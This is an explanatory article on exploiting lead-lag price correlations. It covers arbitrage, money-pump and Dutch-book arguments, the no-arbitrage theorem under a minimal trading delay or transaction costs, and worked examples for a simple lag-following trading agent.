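# Agents that exploit lagged correlations: money pumps, minimal delays and no-arbitrage

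## Lagged correlations, arbitrage and money pumps

A lead-lag relationship is a correlation between past changes in one series and later changes in another. The series that moves first is the leader, the other is the lagger, and the time between their movements is the lag, written θ. Most research concerns prices in financial markets, but the definition fits any two streams of data. Any agent (a person, firm or program) that sees the leader move and can act before the lagger follows may try to exploit the correlation.

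The standard example of a lagged correlation is between a share index and the futures contract on it. The French CAC 40 is a weighted average of the share prices of forty large companies. The buyer of a future on the index locks in a level of the index for a later date. Suppose that both stand at 4,000 (leaving interest and dividends aside) when a central bank unexpectedly cuts its rate. Traders who expect shares to rise buy the future, since one order gives them a stake in all forty companies, and its price jumps to 4,010 within a fraction of a second. The index catches up only as people trade the forty shares one by one. Until then, anyone watching the future can predict fairly well where the index will go next. Hayashi and Koike (2017), in *No arbitrage and lead-lag relationships*, cite many studies that found futures leading the index, and others that found the returns of large firms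 leading those of small ones.

### Why one price moves first

News reaches different markets at different speeds. According to *Price Discovery in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2025), an instrument that consistently leads another probably reflects new information sooner. Traders with fresh news tend to go where they can trade large amounts cheaply. Futures suit them because a small deposit controls a large position.

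Differences in liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell, can produce a lag even when access to news is equal. Li, Chen and Liu (2025), in *High-frequency lead-lag relationships in the Chinese stock index futures market*, compared futures that track the same index on the same exchange and differ only in expiry date. The exchange sends out new prices for all of them together, about every 500 milliseconds. The most heavily traded contract, usually the one closest to expiry, still led the others by one update. Li and colleagues attribute this lead mainly to the contract's liquidity.

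Some prices also update rarely, which can make a lag appear in the data where none exists. A share that last traded twenty seconds ago will seem to trail anything that trades every second. Huth and Abergel (2012), in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships Empirical facts*, simulated two random series that moved at the same instants with a correlation of 0.8, then sampled them at random times, one more often than the other. When they filled the gaps by carrying the last observed value forward, as analysts commonly do, the series with more observations appeared to lead. This false lead grew stronger as the difference in sampling rates increased.

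### Measuring the lag

To avoid this trap, researchers use an estimator that Hayashi and Yoshida published in 2005. It needs no common clock. Take each change in series X between two consecutive observations, and each change in series Y likewise. Multiply the two changes whenever their time intervals overlap, add up the products, and scale the sum so that it behaves like a correlation. To test for a lag, shift all the timestamps of Y back by a trial amount ℓ and repeat:

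$$\hat{\rho}(\ell)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} r^X_i\, r^Y_j\, \mathbf{1}\{I^X_i \text{ overlaps } I^Y_j-\ell\}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r^X_i)^2\,\sum_j (r^Y_j)^2}}$$

r stands for a change and I for the interval over which it happened. The estimate of θ is the ℓ at which the correlation is strongest. The lead/lag ratio is the sum of squared correlations at positive shifts divided by the sum at negative shifts. A ratio above 1 means that X forecasts Y better than Y forecasts X.

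Huth and Abergel applied both measures to three months of European trading data from 2010, with timestamps to the millisecond. The CAC 40 future led the shares of the oil company Total, a member of the index, by 0.6 seconds on average, with a ratio of 2.12. The ratio for the carmakers Renault and Peugeot was only 1.15. In one pair the order was reversed, and Nestlé shares, which made up about a quarter of the Swiss index, led the future on that index. Huth and Abergel also generated artificial series with the real timestamps but no true lag. The ratio for these series was 1, so uneven trading did not produce the lags in the real data.

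Huth and Abergel used recent moves in the futures contract to predict the direction of Total's next price change, and were right 60.3% of the time. A trader who could deal at the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers would have made 0.004% per trade. But traders who want to deal immediately have to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one, and after that cost the same strategy lost 0.0273% per trade. Total's price typically moved less than half a tick (the smallest price step) in response to a move in the futures contract, while the gap between the two offers averaged almost two ticks.

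That result does not hold for every strategy. Li and colleagues tested a rule that bets on the leader falling back after it has got too far ahead of the lagger. The rule made money after costs in their simulation on recorded Chinese prices. How much a trader can earn from a real lag, if anything, therefore depends on the cost of trading on it.

### Arbitrage, strict and statistical

In mathematical finance, an arbitrage is a strategy that starts with nothing, never loses, and gains with positive probability. Hayashi and Koike write the last two conditions as P(V ≥ 0) = 1 and P(V > 0) > 0, where V is the strategy's final value. Suppose a share sells for 100 dollars on one exchange while a buyer on another offers 101. A trader who buys and sells at the same moment keeps 1 dollar, whatever happens to the price afterwards. A free lottery ticket also meets the definition, because the gain need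 not be certain.

Statistical arbitrage is looser than strict arbitrage, because a strategy that starts with nothing and gains on average qualifies even if it can lose. *Robust Arbitrage Conditions for Financial Markets* (2020) notes that the term has no universal definition, and the definitions in use differ in how much loss they allow. Rein, Rüschendorf and Schmidt (2019), in *Generalized statistical arbitrage concepts and related gain strategies*, arrange many of them in one family. Each requires the average gain to be positive overall and at least zero given some chosen information about the outcome. If that information is complete, no outcome may be a loss, and the definition reduces to strict arbitrage. The most permissive definition uses no information and requires only a positive average gain, which makes it the useful one for lagged correlations.

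If an agent follows a leader and is right 60% of the time, winning 1 dollar when right and losing 1 dollar when wrong, it gains 20 cents per trade on average. Over 100 independent trades, its expected gain is 20 dollars and its chance of ending with a loss is a little under 2%. That chance never reaches exactly zero, however many trades the agent makes, so the strategy is not arbitrage in the strict sense.

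*Statistical Arbitrage in the Black-Scholes Framework* (2014) gives a stricter definition, due to Hogan and co-authors. It requires that, over unlimited time, the expected profit stay positive, the probability of an overall loss shrink to zero, and the variance of the profit, divided by the time elapsed, also shrink to zero. The agent with fixed 1-dollar stakes meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because every trade adds the same amount of variance.

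### Money pumps

A money pump, an idea from decision theory, is like arbitrage seen from the loser's side. The agent accepts each trade in a series, but together the trades leave it worse off for certain, and someone can repeat them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the classic story, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey. A dean has three contracts to offer a candidate: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A), an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large.

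The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean a bribe of 20 dollars to replace it with C, another 20 dollars to replace C with B, and a third 20 dollars to replace B with A. The candidate is then back with A, 60 dollars poorer, and has the same reasons as before to start again.

A candidate who foresees the whole sequence would avoid this pump by taking C and stopping, because accepting B leads to paying for A at the last step, and the candidate prefers C to A minus the payment. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a different order of offers that works even against a candidate with foresight. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave the candidate with A and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B; if the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C; and after a third refusal the candidate keeps A for free. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that they would take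 C over A at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the candidate pays the fee if it is small enough.

The candidate could still resolve at the outset to refuse everything. Gustafsson replies that to carry this out, the candidate would have to turn down C at the last step despite preferring it, which he regards as irrational in itself. Defenders of resolute choice dispute this.

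For lagged correlations, the more important part of the argument is that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance and the exploiter must not rely on knowledge the agent lacks. Gustafsson, following Schwartz, grants that losing to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show irrationality.

### Coherent beliefs that are wrong

Beliefs, like preferences, can be exploited through what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. That person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends 1.02 dollars, gets 1 dollar back and loses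 2 cents either way.

An agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability cannot be made to lose in every outcome, as Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. If the agent buys or sells each bet at the price that its own probability makes fair, then every bet has an expected gain of zero under those probabilities, and so does any finite collection of bets. A quantity that averages zero across the possible outcomes cannot be negative in all of them, so the agent must break even or gain in at least one.

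That proof doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate. Suppose an agent has noticed a lag and believes, coherently, that the lagger will follow the leader 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A seller who knows this repeatedly offers the agent a bet that costs 80 cents and pays 1 dollar if the lagger follows. Over 100 bets, the agent pays 80 dollars and collects 60 on average, so it loses an average of 20 dollars even though it wins most of its bets. This isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because a lucky run could leave the agent in profit, but that becomes very unlikely after a few thousand bets.

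The distinction is less clear when the other party already knows the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bettor who gives a known truth a probability below 1 faces a sure loss, unless "sure loss" covers only losses that do not depend on contingent facts. A counterparty who has seen the leader move, when the agent has not, is partway to knowing the result.

### Who exploits whom, and which delay

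An agent that acts on a lagged correlation can cause or suffer such a loss. When it sees the leader rise, it can buy the lagger at the old price and sell after the lagger has moved, profiting at the expense of whoever sold at the old price. But a rival can also profit from the agent's reaction. Suppose the agent buys 1,000 units of the lagger whenever the leader jumps. A rival who knows this rule can buy those units just beforehand at 100 dollars each and sell them to the agent at 100.10, gaining 100 dollars without needing an opinion on what the lagger is worth. With enough money, the rival might even set off the jump in the leader.

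The second direction does not require an agent that trades for profit. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, describe a consumer who buys one unit of good 1 and two of good 2 when their prices are 1 and 2 dollars. When the prices swap, the consumer buys two of good 1 and one of good 2. Each time the consumer buys more of the more expensive good and spends 5 dollars. Buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost 4 dollars each time, so a middleman who buys in that order and supplies the consumer makes 2 dollars in total. One explanation they consider is that the consumer has sensible tastes but acts on outdated prices. If prices alternate, a delay of one period produces this pattern. They call the 2 dollars a money pump. This sense of the term is wider than Gustafsson's, because the consumer loses money by not knowing the current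 price.

Whether an agent can profit from a lag and whether a rival can profit from the agent are separate questions. An agent whose costs would cancel any profit from the lag may still lose money to a rival who can foresee its orders. Another agent may earn well from the lag on most days but lose to such a rival on a few.

Three kinds of delay are easy to confuse. The waiting time, h, is the minimum time between two trades by the same trader. The reaction delay, d, is the time between an agent's receiving information and its action taking effect, including any pause that an exchange adds to incoming orders. A trader with a long waiting time may still react within a millisecond once it is allowed to trade, and a trader may send orders continuously even if a long reaction delay makes them all late. The settlement period is the longer time over which an outcome is settled, such as the months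 before an election decides a bet, or the many rounds of a repeated game over which a player's score is totalled.

Hayashi and Koike proved that standard models of lead-lag markets, which allow arbitrage when trading is frictionless, no longer allow it if traders must wait a fixed time between trades, however short. Their theorem concerns the agent's own riskless profit from the lag. It does not cover reaction delays, settlement periods, or the profit that others can make from the way the agent reacts.

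## The theorem: no riskless profit once trades must be spaced apart

Lead-lag relationships are hard to fit into the standard mathematics of prices, which usually assumes that markets offer no arbitrage because traders would quickly take any riskless profit until it disappeared. In a frictionless market, where trading costs nothing and anyone can trade at every instant, this assumption restricts how prices can move, and two prices with a lag between them violate this restriction. Hayashi and Koike reconcile the theory with the lags in real data by adding a friction, which can be very small.

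### Why a frictionless market cannot contain a lag

A martingale, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game, is a quantity whose expected future value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A semimartingale is, roughly, a martingale plus a trend that may change direction but covers only a finite distance in a finite time. Guasoni, Rásonyi and Schachermayer (2008), in *Consistent price systems and face-lifting pricing under transaction costs*, recall a theorem of Delbaen and Schachermayer. If a continuous price in a frictionless market is not a semimartingale, traders can obtain a "free lunch with vanishing risk", a sequence of strategies whose worst possible loss shrinks to zero while the gain does not.

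A simple model shows how a lag leads to this. Hoffmann, Rosenbaum and Yoshida (2013), in *Estimation of the lead-lag parameter from non-synchronous data*, build it from two independent Brownian motions, B and W. Brownian motion is the usual model of random price movement. Its change over any interval follows a bell curve with variance equal to the interval's length, and is independent of all earlier changes. The leader X and the lagger Y are

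$$X_t = x_0+\sigma_1 B_t,\qquad Y_t = y_0+\sigma_2\left(\rho\, B_{t-\theta}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;W_{t-\theta}\right)$$

σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the movements. ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the correlation between the lagger's changes and the changes that the leader made θ earlier. The first term in the brackets copies the leader's past, and the second is noise that belongs to the lagger alone. Someone who watched only one of the two prices would see a martingale. Someone who watches both already knows part of the lagger's next move.

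To exploit that knowledge, the trader divides one unit of time into n equal intervals, each no longer than θ. At the start of each interval, the trader looks up how much the leader changed in the matching interval θ earlier, and holds that many units of the lagger until the interval ends. If the leader fell, the trader sells borrowed units and buys them back at the end. The total gain is the sum of the leader's changes, each multiplied by the lagger's change θ later. Hoffmann and colleagues use the same sum to estimate the lag, and prove that it converges to ρσ₁σ₂ with probability one as n grows. If σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the gain averages 0.5 for any n, and its standard deviation is √(1.25/n), about 0.11 for 100 intervals and 0.011 for 10,000. If ρ is negative, the trader reverses every position.

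The positions shrink as n grows, because the leader moves less in a shorter interval. If the pair of prices were a semimartingale, the gains would have to shrink towards zero along with the positions. The gains stay near 0.5, so the pair cannot be a semimartingale.

### Fractional Brownian motion and the waiting time

Mathematicians had already met this difficulty with a single price. Mandelbrot advocated fractional Brownian motion as a model of prices. Its consecutive changes over equal intervals have correlation 2^(2H−1) − 1, where H is a number between 0 and 1. For ordinary Brownian motion, where H = 1/2, the correlation is zero. With H = 0.75 it is about 0.41, so rises tend to follow rises, and with H below 1/2 it is negative, so falls tend to follow rises. Unless H = 1/2, then, past changes in the price help predict the next one. *Fractional processes as models in stochastic finance*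 (Bender, Sottinen and Valkeila, 2010) shows that a trader can exploit this much as in the lead-lag model. Betting in every interval that the last change will repeat (or reverse, if H is below 1/2) brings a gain that converges to a positive constant as the intervals shrink.

In 1997 Rogers used this memory to construct an arbitrage. As Bender and colleagues describe it, the strategy resembles doubling the stake after every loss, so that the first win recovers all earlier losses. Plain doubling can run up enormous losses before that win, but Rogers kept the running loss within any limit set in advance by avoiding intervals in which the price's past made a fall likely. Because the strategy must finish by a fixed time, the trader may need to make any number of trades at ever shorter intervals.

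*Arbitrage in fractional Brownian motion models* (Cheridito, 2003) constructs further arbitrage strategies for these prices, then rules them out by requiring a minimum time between trades. *No arbitrage without semimartingales* (Jarrow, Protter and Sayit, 2009) extends the idea to many other prices and names the permitted strategies the Cheridito class. The trader can choose any waiting time, however short, but cannot shorten it later, so they cannot place trades arbitrarily close together to exploit a brief opportunity.

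Bender and colleagues give an example in which the price is a Brownian motion plus a trend equal to t^(1/4), where t is the time since the start. The trend is so steep at first that, for a short and unpredictable time, the price is certain to stay above its starting value. A trader can buy at the start and sell as soon as the price has either risen by 1 or fallen back to where it began. This strategy never loses and sometimes wins, so it is an arbitrage with one purchase and one sale. But if the trader has to hold for at least h, the price may be below the purchase price by the time the trader can sell.

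Jarrow and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. It applies to any arbitrage-free continuous price that never stops fluctuating, in the sense that its squared movements over any period of length h add up to at least some fixed amount. If a bounded disturbance is added to such a price, the sum still offers no arbitrage in the Cheridito class, however predictable the disturbance is, because the random part can always move further than the disturbance during the wait between trades. The result can fail when the disturbance is unbounded. For example, the absolute value of a Brownian motion that starts at zero is kept from going negative by an upward push that has no bound. Anyone who buys at the start and holds makes a riskless profit, however long the wait.

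Peyre (2015), in *No simple arbitrage for fractional Brownian motion*, completed a proof that no strategy with a limited number of trades is an arbitrage for fractional Brownian motion, even without a minimum wait between trades. Hayashi and Koike do not prove as strong a result for lagged prices, and their argument uses the wait.

### What a trader in the Cheridito class may do

A strategy in the class consists of trading times τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ and a list φⱼ of the units of each asset that the trader holds between τⱼ and τⱼ₊₁. If S is the list of prices, the trader's final gain is

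$$V_T=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\varphi_j\cdot\left(S_{\tau_{j+1}}-S_{\tau_j}\right),\qquad \tau_{j+1}-\tau_j\ge h>0$$

The trader can choose each trading time and holding using the whole history of both prices, and can react to it instantly. Positions can be of any size. The definition also doesn't limit losses along the way. The standard theory needs such a limit to exclude doubling strategies, but here the wait between trades makes it unnecessary because it caps the number of trades before the closing time. The wait applies across both assets, so a trader who has just bought the lagger must also wait before trading the leader.

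This class leaves out some ordinary behaviour, and Sayit (2013) calls it very restrictive in *Absence of arbitrage in a general framework*. It excludes an order to sell as soon as the price has risen by 1 dollar, since the price might rise that far in less than h, but includes an order to sell at the first such moment after h has passed. To allow the first kind of order, Bender and colleagues define a wider class in which the minimal wait can depend on the price's path. They prove for a single asset that the condition at the centre of Hayashi and Koike's argument excludes arbitrage in the wider class too. The t^(1/4) example shows that this condition does not exclude every arbitrage with finitely many trades. To exclude them all, many models also need a condition on how a price crosses its current level, which Bender worked out in *Simple arbitrage* (2012).

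### How unpredictable paths rule out arbitrage

The central condition goes by the name of conditional full support. Pick any moment t₀ and suppose that anything at all has happened up to then. Draw any continuous future path for the prices, starting from where they are now, and choose any margin ε above zero. The prices have conditional full support if there is always some chance that they will stay within the margin of the drawn path until the closing time T:

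$$P\left(\sup_{t_0\le t\le T}\left\|X_t-X_{t_0}-f(t)\right\|<\varepsilon\;\middle|\;\text{history up to }t_0\right)>0$$

Here X is the list of both prices (or their logarithms) and f is the drawn path, measured from the present values. The path has one line for each price, and the prices must be able to follow both lines at once. The probability that they do can be very small, but it must be greater than zero.

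This implies a second property, the up-and-down condition, which Jarrow and colleagues introduced for one asset and Sayit extended to several. It requires that, for any two trading times at least h apart, every combination of price rises and falls between them has a positive probability, whatever the trader knows at the earlier time. With two assets, both prices may rise, both may fall, or either may rise while the other falls.

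Suppose a trader buys the lagger at 100 dollars and must wait at least one second before selling. Consider a path on which the lagger falls steadily by 1 cent per second. If the actual price stays within half a cent of this path, it is below 100 dollars from the end of the first second onwards, so the trader loses no matter when they sell. If the wait is only a millisecond, the same path works with a margin of half a thousandth of a cent. Without a minimal wait, no margin would be narrow enough, because the trader could sell so soon that a price within the margin might still be above 100 dollars.

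The condition has to cover combinations because traders can combine positions. For example, if two prices can each rise or fall but the second always does better than the first, buying the second and selling the first short is an arbitrage. The up-and-down condition excludes such a pair because it requires some chance that the first price rises while the second falls.

The result for single positions extends to whole strategies. Suppose that some sequence of positions, each held for at least h, were an arbitrage. If the positions before the last one can lose money, the last position must be certain to win whenever they do. If they never lose and sometimes gain, they are already an arbitrage, and we can repeat the argument with this shorter sequence. If they always earn exactly zero, the last position is an arbitrage by itself. Because the sequence is finite, the argument must end at a single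 position that never loses and sometimes wins. But no such position exists, since a trader who holds the lagger and is short the leader, for example, has some chance of seeing the lagger fall and the leader rise, and then the position loses.

For one asset, Jarrow and colleagues proved that the up-and-down condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For several assets, it is only sufficient. Sayit gives the example of a market in which every asset's price is the same martingale. This market has no arbitrage, even though one price never rises while another falls.

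### The theorem and its conditions

Hayashi and Koike's own contribution is to show that prices with a lag between them have conditional full support. They work with the logarithms of prices, which rise and fall with the prices. In their model, which is more flexible than the simple one above, the volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and the correlation ρ can vary over time on a fixed schedule. Each log-price can also contain another continuous component, such as a trend, that is independent of the Brownian motions.

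The proof begins by writing the two Brownian motions, B¹ for the leader and B² for the lagger, in terms of three independent sources of randomness:

$$dB^1_t=\pm\sqrt{|\rho|}\,dW^1_t+\sqrt{1-|\rho|}\,dW^2_t,\qquad dB^2_{t+\theta}=\sqrt{|\rho|}\,dW^1_t+\sqrt{1-|\rho|}\,dW^3_t$$

W¹ is a shared source that moves the leader now and the lagger θ later, and the sign in front of it is the sign of ρ. W² moves only the leader, and W³ only the lagger. With ρ = 0.64, the shared source has a weight of 0.8 in each price and the private noise a weight of 0.6, so the shared source accounts for 64% of the variance. (During the first θ of the trading period, before any of the leader's moves since the start could reach the lagger, another independent source moves the lagger.)

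A trader who has just seen the leader rise sharply cannot be certain that the lagger will follow. The leader's record contains a good deal of information about the shared part of the lagger's moves up to θ ahead, but none about W³, which affects only the lagger and which the trader can detect only after the lagger has moved. A Brownian motion has a positive chance of staying within any margin of any continuous path, provided that its volatility does not vanish. So whatever course the shared part takes, there is some chance that the lagger's private noise will make up the difference between that course and any chosen path. The same holds for the leader, which has its own noise. Because the two noises are independent, the pair has a positive chance of staying close to any two continuous paths at once, even unrelated ones, a property called conditional full support.

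The first theorem rules out arbitrage in this market for every strategy in the Cheridito class under three conditions. The additional components must be independent of the Brownian motions, both volatilities must be nonzero, and the correlation must not be exactly 1 or −1. The last two conditions may fail only on a set of times with total length zero. The lag can have any length.

Real lags may be less tidy than a single θ. One price might lead in the fast movements and trail in the slow ones. The second theorem allows for this by splitting the two Brownian motions into waves of different frequencies λ. A function f(λ) describes how the waves of one match those of the other. Its size |f(λ)| runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect match, and its angle gives the lag at that frequency. (Signal engineers call the square of |f(λ)| the coherence.) In the simple model, |f(λ)| equals |ρ|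 at every frequency. The second theorem takes the volatilities as constant and above zero, and again requires the additional components to be independent. It excludes arbitrage in the Cheridito class if, for some λ₀ above zero,

$$\int_{\lambda_0}^{\infty}\frac{\log\left(1-|f(\lambda)|\right)}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda>-\infty$$

The quantity 1 − |f(λ)| is the share of private noise at frequency λ, so the integral condition holds unless that noise fades too quickly at high frequencies. It holds whenever |f(λ)| stays below some number smaller than 1 at high frequencies. It also holds if the noise fades like e^(−√λ), but fails if the noise fades like e^(−λ). Low frequencies do not affect the condition, so two prices can match perfectly in their slow movements, provided that enough private noise remains in the fast ones.

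Hayashi and Koike apply the result to an earlier model of theirs, in which every band of frequencies has its own correlation and lag. The result rules out riskless profit in that model if the correlations do not approach 1 or −1 as the frequency increases.

### Transaction costs instead of a wait

Both theorems have a second part, about traders who can trade continuously but pay a proportional cost on each trade, such as 0.1% of its value. Under the same conditions, no such trader has an arbitrage, however small the cost, as long as their losses along the way stay within some limit.

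*No arbitrage under transaction costs, with fractional Brownian motion and beyond* (Guasoni, 2006) had identified the reason in work on single prices. If at every moment there is some chance that the price will hardly move again before the closing time, a trader who pays to open a position risks never recovering that cost. Conditional full support guarantees this risk, since a flat line is one of the paths that prices can follow.

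A more general tool is the consistent price system, which Guasoni and colleagues adopted from earlier work. It is an imaginary price that always lies between what a seller receives and what a buyer pays after costs, and that is a martingale under some reassignment of probabilities that doesn't change which events are possible. Trading at the imaginary price without costs is always at least as good as trading at the real price with costs. If losses are limited, trading a martingale can't produce an arbitrage, so trading at the less favourable real prices can't either. Guasoni and colleagues proved that every continuous price with conditional full support has a consistent price system for costs of any size, and Hayashi and Koike's two theorems include the same conclusion for lagged prices.

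Guasoni and colleagues call it unsettling that results with transaction costs do not approach the frictionless ones as the costs shrink to zero. The same jump occurs as the minimum waiting time between trades shrinks to zero. A strategy is an arbitrage only if its probability of loss is zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of loss rules it out just as a one-in-two chance does. Shrinking the friction can make a loss less and less likely without making it impossible.

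A cost can therefore remove strict arbitrage even if it is far too small to turn an average profit into an average loss. The trading costs in Huth and Abergel's test were large enough to cause such a loss.

### When the correlation is perfect

The condition on the correlation is there for a good reason. Set ρ = 1 in the simple model, and the lagger's private noise disappears. The lagger becomes an exact copy of the leader, rescaled and θ late. Suppose that the waiting time h is no longer than θ. The lagger's change over the next h is then

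$$Y_{t+h}-Y_t=\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\left(X_{t+h-\theta}-X_{t-\theta}\right)$$

Since h ≤ θ, t + h − θ is no later than t, so the trader knows the right-hand side before trading. If it is positive, the trader buys the lagger at t and sells it at t + h. If it is negative, the trader sells the lagger short at t and buys it back at t + h. The probability that it is exactly zero is zero, so one round trip is certain to make a profit.

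Suppose the lag is one second, the wait h is half a second, and the two volatilities are equal. The trader sees that the leader rose by 3 cents in the half-second that began one second ago. The lagger will therefore rise by 3 cents in the next half-second, so if the trader buys 1,000 units of it now and sells them half a second later, he earns 30 dollars without risk. The two trades are h apart, as the Cheridito class requires.

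The correlation only has to be perfect for a stretch at least as long as the wait h, not all day. The trade fails if h is longer than the lag θ, because the lagger's movement during the last part of the wait then copies moves that the leader has yet to make when the trade opens. If a venue set its price by copying another market's price after a fixed delay, the trade would work there only if the wait were no longer than that delay.

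### The length of the wait and the limits of the model

When the correlation is imperfect, any minimal wait h > 0 excludes arbitrage, however short it is relative to the lag θ. If the lag is one second, a wait of one microsecond is enough, even though the trader could then trade about a million times before the lagger catches up. Every real trader has some minimal wait, if only because computers work in discrete steps, so real traders would have no strict arbitrage in this model even if no exchange slowed them down. The theorem is not an argument for imposing a delay, and it can't be used to decide how long a delay should be.

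The risk that prevents arbitrage can also be too small to matter. Suppose ρ = 0.99 and, over the last θ, the leader has risen by three times its standard deviation for a period of that length. A trader buys the lagger and sells it θ later. This trade is still not an arbitrage, because it loses money if the lagger's private noise cancels the entire expected rise, but that is the only way it can lose, and the probability is about 1 in 10^98.

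The theorem also does not exclude expected profit, since the strategy that gains ρσ₁σ₂ on average belongs to the Cheridito class if its intervals are at least h long. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that constraints such as a maximal trading frequency and transaction costs can erase this statistical arbitrage. In their model, the transaction costs would have to erase it.

The result also assumes that the trader knows only the history of the two prices. Knowing less cannot create an arbitrage, but extra information about the lagger's private noise can. For example, a broker who sees a client's large order for the lagger before it reaches the market may be able to predict some of the movement that the proof treats as unpredictable. The model also assumes that prices move continuously, so the theorem does not strictly apply when they jump, as when a rate cut lifts a future by 10 points at once.

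For a market with several agents, the model's most important simplification is that nobody's trades affect prices. A trader can buy a million units of the lagger without raising its price, and cannot move the leader's price. This rules out dynamic arbitrage, in which a trader profits on average from a round trip of purchases and sales because their own orders move the price. It also excludes rivals who raise the lagger's price by buying just ahead of the trader, or who push up the leader's price to make the trader buy.

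## A simple lag-following agent, with numbers

The theorem does not establish how much an agent can earn from a lag on average, or how badly a rival can hurt it. The calculations below illustrate both for one very simple agent. They use the two-price model of the previous section, in which the lagger partly copies what the leader did θ earlier. They assume that the agent knows the lag θ and the correlation ρ, and they leave out costs at first.

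The agent looks at how the leader has changed over the last θ. If the leader has risen, the agent buys one unit of the lagger, and if it has fallen, the agent sells one unit short. After a further θ it closes the position and applies the rule again. (If ρ is negative, it does the opposite.)

### The gain from one trade

Let σ be the standard deviation of the lagger's change over one second. Over θ seconds the standard deviation is σ√θ, because the variance of Brownian motion grows in proportion to time. Let U be the leader's change over the last θ, divided by its own standard deviation. The lagger's change over the next θ is then

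$$V=\sigma\sqrt{\theta}\left(\rho\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;N\right)$$

where N is the lagger's private noise. U and N are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent gains V if U is positive and −V if U is negative. The noise averages zero in both cases. What remains is ρσ√θ times the average size of U, which is √(2/π), or about 0.798:

$$\text{mean gain}=|\rho|\,\sigma\sqrt{\theta}\,\sqrt{2/\pi},\qquad \text{chance of loss}=\frac{\arccos|\rho|}{\pi}$$

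The second formula follows from plotting U and N as the coordinates of a point, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The trade loses when U and V have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos|ρ|. Together the wedges take up a fraction arccos|ρ|/π of the full circle.

With ρ = 0.6, the mean gain is 0.479σ√θ and the chance of loss is 29.5%. If the lag is one second and σ is 1 cent, the agent earns an average of 0.479 cents per unit. The examples below use these values.

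The rule depends on knowing the lag. Ito and Nakagawa (2020), in *NAPLES; Mining the lead-lag relationship from non-synchronous and high-frequency data*, use almost the same rule to measure lags, scoring each trade only by whether the lagger moved the right way. They prove that the average score is greatest when the lag equals the interval between trades, and zero when the lag is at least twice that interval. If the true lag is 1.5 seconds and the agent still trades every second, only half of the leader's observed move helps predict the lagger's next move. The effective correlation drops to 0.3 and the chance of loss rises to 40%. Such errors are likely because lags change. Ito and Nakagawa found that the lag between the Australian and New Zealand dollars shifted before important economic announcements.

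### A hundred trades in a row

The agent's trades do not overlap, so their results are independent. Over 100 trades, its average total gain is 47.9 cents per unit, with a standard deviation of 8.8 cents. To lose money overall, it would have to finish more than five standard deviations below that average. The chance of this is about 2.5 in 100 million under the normal approximation, and the exact figure is closer to 2 in 100 million.

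This is still not an arbitrage, because the agent could lose money. But the risk is negligible for someone deciding whether to run it. The run takes one minute and forty seconds.

### Adding a reaction delay

Now let the agent's orders take effect d after it sees the leader's price. By then the lagger has already made part of the predicted move. The part still to come reflects the leader's most recent θ − d of movement, so a well-designed agent looks only at that stretch and holds the lagger for θ − d. Its mean gain is

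$$0.479\,\sigma\sqrt{\theta-d}$$

With a delay of half a second, the agent earns 0.339 cents per trade instead of 0.479. At d = θ the gain is zero, because the lagger has by then fully copied what the agent saw.

An agent that ignores its own delay and keeps using the leader's whole last second does worse, because part of its signal comes from moves the lagger has already copied. Its mean gain is 0.479σ√θ(1 − d/θ), so a half-second delay halves its profit instead of reducing it by 29%.

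The well-designed agent still wins 70.5% of its trades at any delay shorter than the lag, but it wins less per trade as the delay grows, so costs take a larger share of its gains. If opening and closing a position costs 0.3 cents per unit, the agent keeps 0.179 cents per trade without a delay. With a delay of more than about 0.6 seconds, it loses money on average, although the signal is still good.

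### Adding a waiting time

A waiting time h of up to one second does not reduce this agent's profit, since it trades only once a second and uses a single order to close the old position and open the next. It would reduce the profit of a faster agent. Trading every hundredth of a second brings only 0.048 cents per trade, but with 100 times as many trades the total gain is ten times as large. A faster agent would also be less sensitive to a reaction delay, because what the leader did half a second ago predicts what the lagger will do half a second from now. Trading costs limit this kind of trading more than either delay does. At 0.3 cents per trade, even trading every tenth of a second loses money.

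A waiting time longer than the lag does affect the original agent. With h = 10 seconds, the agent has to hold each position for ten seconds, of which it can predict only the first. The other nine seconds leave the average gain at 0.479 cents but raise the variance of a trade from 0.77 to 9.77 squared cents, so a single trade now loses 44% of the time. To be as sure of a profit as before, the agent needs 9.77/0.77, or 12.7, times as many trades, and each trade takes ten times as long. The total time is therefore about 127 times as long, or three and a half hours instead of 100 seconds.

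The agent could shorten this by waiting for unusually large moves in the leader. Large moves may also be better predictors. When Huth and Abergel counted only the leader's moves of at least three ticks in real data, rather than at least half a tick, the correlation with the lagger's later moves roughly doubled.

The following table compares the agent's results over 100 seconds of trading, with one trade per second except in the last row.

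| Setting | Average gain per trade (cents) | Chance of overall loss | Average gain after a 0.3-cent cost | Chance of overall loss after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.479 | 2 in 100 million | 0.179 | 2% |
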